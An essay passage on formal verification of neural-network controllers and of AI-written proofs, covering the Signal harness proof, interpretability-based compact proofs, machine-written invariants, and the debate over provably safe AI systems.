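This safeguard does not help if the approved specification is too weak. Verification usually exposes a specification that is too strong, as when Reluplex returned counterexamples to property φ₂ of ACAS Xu for 35 networks, but one that is too weak passes without any warning. DeepMind's researchers tested for this by putting two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports. Two bugs are a small sample, but engineers could use the same test for controllers. A VCAS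 network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is obviously bad, and testing it would have exposed the exemption that lets it pass.

The theorem covers a small test harness for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole app, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proof relies on contracts and assumptions for the low-level cryptography.

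*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes another project that verified code at this lower level. Its system, CryptoProver, worked on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. Given contracts for the library's public functions and a fixed set of trusted facts about arithmetic, CryptoProver wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99 in AI model fees. The proofs cover the portable version of the library but not the versions that use vector instructions for speed.

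The dollar figure leaves out the work of writing the contracts, and several teams report that this kind of work now takes most of the effort. Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind paper as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of the team's effort went into specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a company's account of checking a cryptographic protocol, describes dozens of rounds of human review for statements and definitions. It compares a theorem that takes a few lines to state with a protocol whose statement can take a thousand lines of Lean. In an extreme case from pure mathematics, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a machine-written proof of about 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one sentence.

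The time AI saves is less certain than these line counts suggest. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, reports that an AI-assisted proof about a component of the programming language Move took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be four or five times faster, but no second team did the work without AI to test the estimate.

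### A million weights are not a million lines of code

Estimates of proof effort that treat each weight in a network as a line of code mean little. On that basis, seL4's ratios give 23 million lines of proof and about 2,300 person-years for a network with a million parameters, and agents working at the pace of the Signal project could write that many lines in 14 weeks.

A programmer writes a line for a reason, such as removing a thread from a queue, and an assertion next to it can state what should now be true of the queue. Nobody chose a weight of 0.037 for a reason. What the network does need not even determine that number. If an engineer doubles all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU neuron and halves the weights that lead out of it, the network computes the same function, because

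½ · ReLU(2z) = ReLU(z)

The engineer can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, and a layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings. The engineer could annotate a single weight with its value but not with its purpose.

The ratio also doesn't account for repetition within a network. Every hidden layer of a simple ReLU network applies the same formula, so one proof about ReLU applies to every neuron. At seL4's ratio, VGG16 would need over three billion lines of proof, yet verifiers proved some of its robustness properties without human annotations inside the network.

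### Four kinds of assertion

Proofs about networks use assertions at several places, and their cost grows for different reasons.

| Assertion | Example | Usual author | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface condition | intruder ahead and approaching: advise a turn | people | the task |
| Invariant | the gap exceeds c²/(2B) | people or a training procedure | the plant |
| Bounds on each neuron | this neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 | the verifier | the network and the input region |
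| Condition on internal features | these neurons together encode the distance to the obstacle | people who study the network | how poorly they understand it |

An interface condition refers only to inputs and outputs, so the query for φ₃ would have the same 14 inequalities for a network a thousand times larger. More advisories or kinds of encounter would lengthen it. Such conditions are hard to write for camera images because of what the pixels represent, and using a smaller network would not make them easier to write.

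Invariants depend on the physics of the system, so the invariant for car following becomes more complicated if the front car may brake but stays the same when engineers retrain the network. If a Lyapunov function is learned, people don't have to find the formula themselves, but checking it still takes a growing amount of effort.

Bound propagation produces the bounds on neurons, and no person needs to read them. A network with ten million neurons needs at least twenty million bounds for a single region, and as many again for each case after a split. Computing and storing them takes time and memory, which people can reduce by retraining the network or choosing smaller regions.

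A condition on internal features could reduce that effort. Suppose people knew that a group of neurons halfway through a braking network encodes the distance to the obstacle to within 0.5 m. A verifier could then prove this for the first half of the network and use it as the premise for the second half, without tracking every combination of neurons across both halves. Zhou and Tripakis's bridge divides a proof in the same way, but between the network and the plant. Dividing it inside the network requires somebody to find such a feature first, and training does not guarantee that one exists.

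### Properties read off from activation patterns

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) presents Prophecy, a tool that searches for such conditions automatically. Prophecy runs a trained network on many inputs and records which neurons in a layer are on or off. A decision-tree learner then looks for a short rule that predicts the output, such as "if neurons 3 and 7 are on and neuron 12 is off, the label is 5". A verifier checks whether the rule holds for every input that produces that on/off pattern, not just the recorded ones.

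The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a rule of this kind. Whenever the second neuron is on, x is greater than 1 and y equals 1. To prove that y is 1 for all x between 2 and 3, a verifier can show that the second neuron is on throughout this range and then apply the rule. It can reuse the rule for any other range above 1.

The researchers applied Prophecy to networks that classify handwritten digits and to the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They used the rules to explain predictions, find regions where the network is robust, and divide proofs into smaller ones. A proven rule is a sound assertion even if no one can say what the neurons represent. This is convenient for verification, but it also means the rule may cover only a small, arbitrary-looking part of the input space.

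*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), which Gopinath also co-wrote, extracts rules that link neuron patterns to features people have labelled in images, including images of a runway. The evidence for these links is statistical. A verifier can prove that a pattern implies an output, but not that the pattern occurs only when there is a shadow on the runway, because "shadow" has no definition in terms of pixels.

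### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing that algorithm can shorten a proof about the network. They trained small transformers to read K numbers and output the largest. The main version reads four numbers between 0 and 63. It has one single-head attention layer and fewer than 10,000 weights.

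There are only 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can establish the network's accuracy by trying them all. This proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes impractical for longer sequences, since there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten numbers.

In the trained networks, the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can use this to bound, for a given largest number, how much weight the smaller ones could draw away from it in the worst case, instead of checking every sequence. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power, and is 262,144 for 64 numbers.

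The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random seeds. Exhaustive checking showed an average accuracy above 99.9%. Proofs of cubic length guaranteed roughly 98%. Proofs below cubic length required replacing the weight matrices with simpler approximations. The best of these proofs guaranteed roughly 83%, and the shortest guaranteed far less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network guaranteed higher accuracy.

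The guarantees weaken because an explanation never accounts for the weights completely. The unexplained part looks like random noise, and a short proof has to assume the worst about it. If 64 leftover terms of size 0.1 have random signs, the size of their sum is typically about 0.8. A proof that does not examine the signs has to allow for 6.4, eight times as much. These factors multiply when the noise passes through several matrices in a row. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks.

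Two later studies extended the method to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains a layer of ReLUs in a network that adds numbers modulo a prime. The neurons approximate an integral, each contributing one thin rectangle, and the paper uses this to bound the layer's output without trying every input. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Its proof ran about three times as fast as exhaustive checking and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Explanations from earlier papers had looked convincing but yielded no useful bound.

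These results bound an average over a finite list of inputs, but a controller's safety proof has to cover every state in a continuous range, including the rare ones on which the explanation fails. None of the controller proofs described so far used an explanation of the network's internal features. Conventional verifiers have also handled much larger networks without one, so the case for internal assertions depends on whether they can help with networks where branch and bound runs out of time.

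### Invariants written by machines

Invariants are a better target for automation because a verifier can reject wrong ones. Suppose a language model proposes d > c²/(4B) as the invariant for car following. With a closing speed of 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², this allows a gap of 30 m, but the car needs 40 m. Checking a single control step finds a state from which the car leaves the proposed set even under full braking, and the model can try again. If the model proposes d > c²/(2B) instead, the proof succeeds, however the model arrived at the formula.

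The number of attempts still matters because each one requires a run of the verifier. In *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023) found that the language models of the time could write correct loop invariants for a class of programs but often needed several attempts. They trained a ranking program to put the invariants most likely to be correct first, which reduced the number of calls to the verifier. CryptoProver's results show that such systems had improved greatly by 2026, at least for code whose public contracts people had already written.

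Models can also propose certificates for physical systems. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov Functions*, trained transformers to read a system's equations and output a formula for V. Finding V for a given system is hard, so they created much of the training data backwards, by choosing V first and then constructing a system that it fits. For V = x² + y², one such system is

ẋ = −x − y · g(x, y) and ẏ = −y + x · g(x, y)

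The terms with g cancel in the rate of change of V, leaving −2x² − 2y² for any g. A complicated g makes the simple solution harder to recognize, and the model has to learn to find it anyway. On random polynomial systems, the best models found a Lyapunov function in roughly 10% of cases, compared with about 1% or less for the standard algorithm.

Those plants had no neural network in the loop. With a network controller, a better guess at V would save training time, but a verifier would still have to check that guess over the whole region.

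Control envelopes may benefit more. An envelope's proof involves only a few variables and some differential equations, not the network, but it can take a lot of specialist effort, as Jeannin and co-authors' work on ACAS X shows. An agent could propose an envelope together with the KeYmaera X tactics to prove it, and the prover's kernel would reject mistakes. People would still have to check that the envelope allows normal driving or flying.

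### The dispute over wider use

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can control very capable AI systems only if those systems provably meet requirements that people have specified. Like the proposal for machines that halt, they propose designing systems so that a proof is possible, rather than verifying whatever system a developer already has. Their proposal also covers the hardware that runs these systems.

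In their plan for neural networks, a network first learns a task, and other AI systems then extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which avoids annotating weights. AI systems also write a proof that the code meets its specification. People don't need to trust any of these systems, because a short, simple program can check the proof.

Rewriting networks as programs has worked on small examples. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Tegmark et al., 2024) describes MIPS, which translates small recurrent networks into Python. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. These tasks have short exact solutions, but recognising a runway may not, and if the extracted program needs millions of constants of its own, rewriting has gained little.

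In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes the plan mainly because the physical world is hard to model and measure, rather than because proofs take too much labour. He argues that a proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as a model of that world is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he thinks the biology is too complex to model adequately. A proof about a real system also needs its starting conditions, and nobody can measure those completely for a human body or a city. He doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, since better models of the world require measurements and experiments as well as reasoning.

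The Signal proof settles part of this dispute in favour of Tegmark and Omohundro. AI agents have now written proofs about code that billions of messages depend on, and anyone can run Lean's checker on the result. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI could do this work for real software. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is part of Signal Shot, a separate project with Signal and Lean FRO to verify the protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust. Metz reports in the New York Times that Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, has co-founded a company to verify software this way. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind is more cautious about scale, and is quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all software.

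But Signal was a favourable case, because cryptographers had spent years defining secrecy and authentication, and the processor's manual specifies what each instruction does. A controller has an equally firm basis for its software, but not for its plant. In Prebet and colleagues' work, "brake" meant something different in the highway simulator than in their model, and proof search inside the model could not have revealed the difference. Metz similarly notes that designers of ordinary applications cannot foresee everything that happens once people use them.

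Easier proof search also does little to reduce the complexity of verifying the networks themselves. Verifying ReLU networks remains NP-complete whether a person or an AI system writes the verifier. An AI system may find better heuristics or a training method that leaves fewer neurons able to switch between active and inactive, and Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition suggests that AI can help build good verifiers. But these improvements don't guarantee that the next network can be verified efficiently.

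AI can draft specifications, compare them with existing documents and test them against known faults, as DeepMind's team did with its agents. But before there is a theorem to prove, someone has to make the medical judgement of whether a dosing controller may risk a day of undertreatment to avoid kidney damage.

Dickson's objection about the physical world is therefore the strongest one left, though it matters more for some uses than for others. A model of two cars on a straight road needs a handful of variables, and engineers can measure braking force and check the model's predictions while the car drives. For a patient on vancomycin, agents could redo the proof with new constants before every dose with little effort, but they would still need blood tests to determine the drug's volume of distribution and the rate at which that patient's kidneys clear it.
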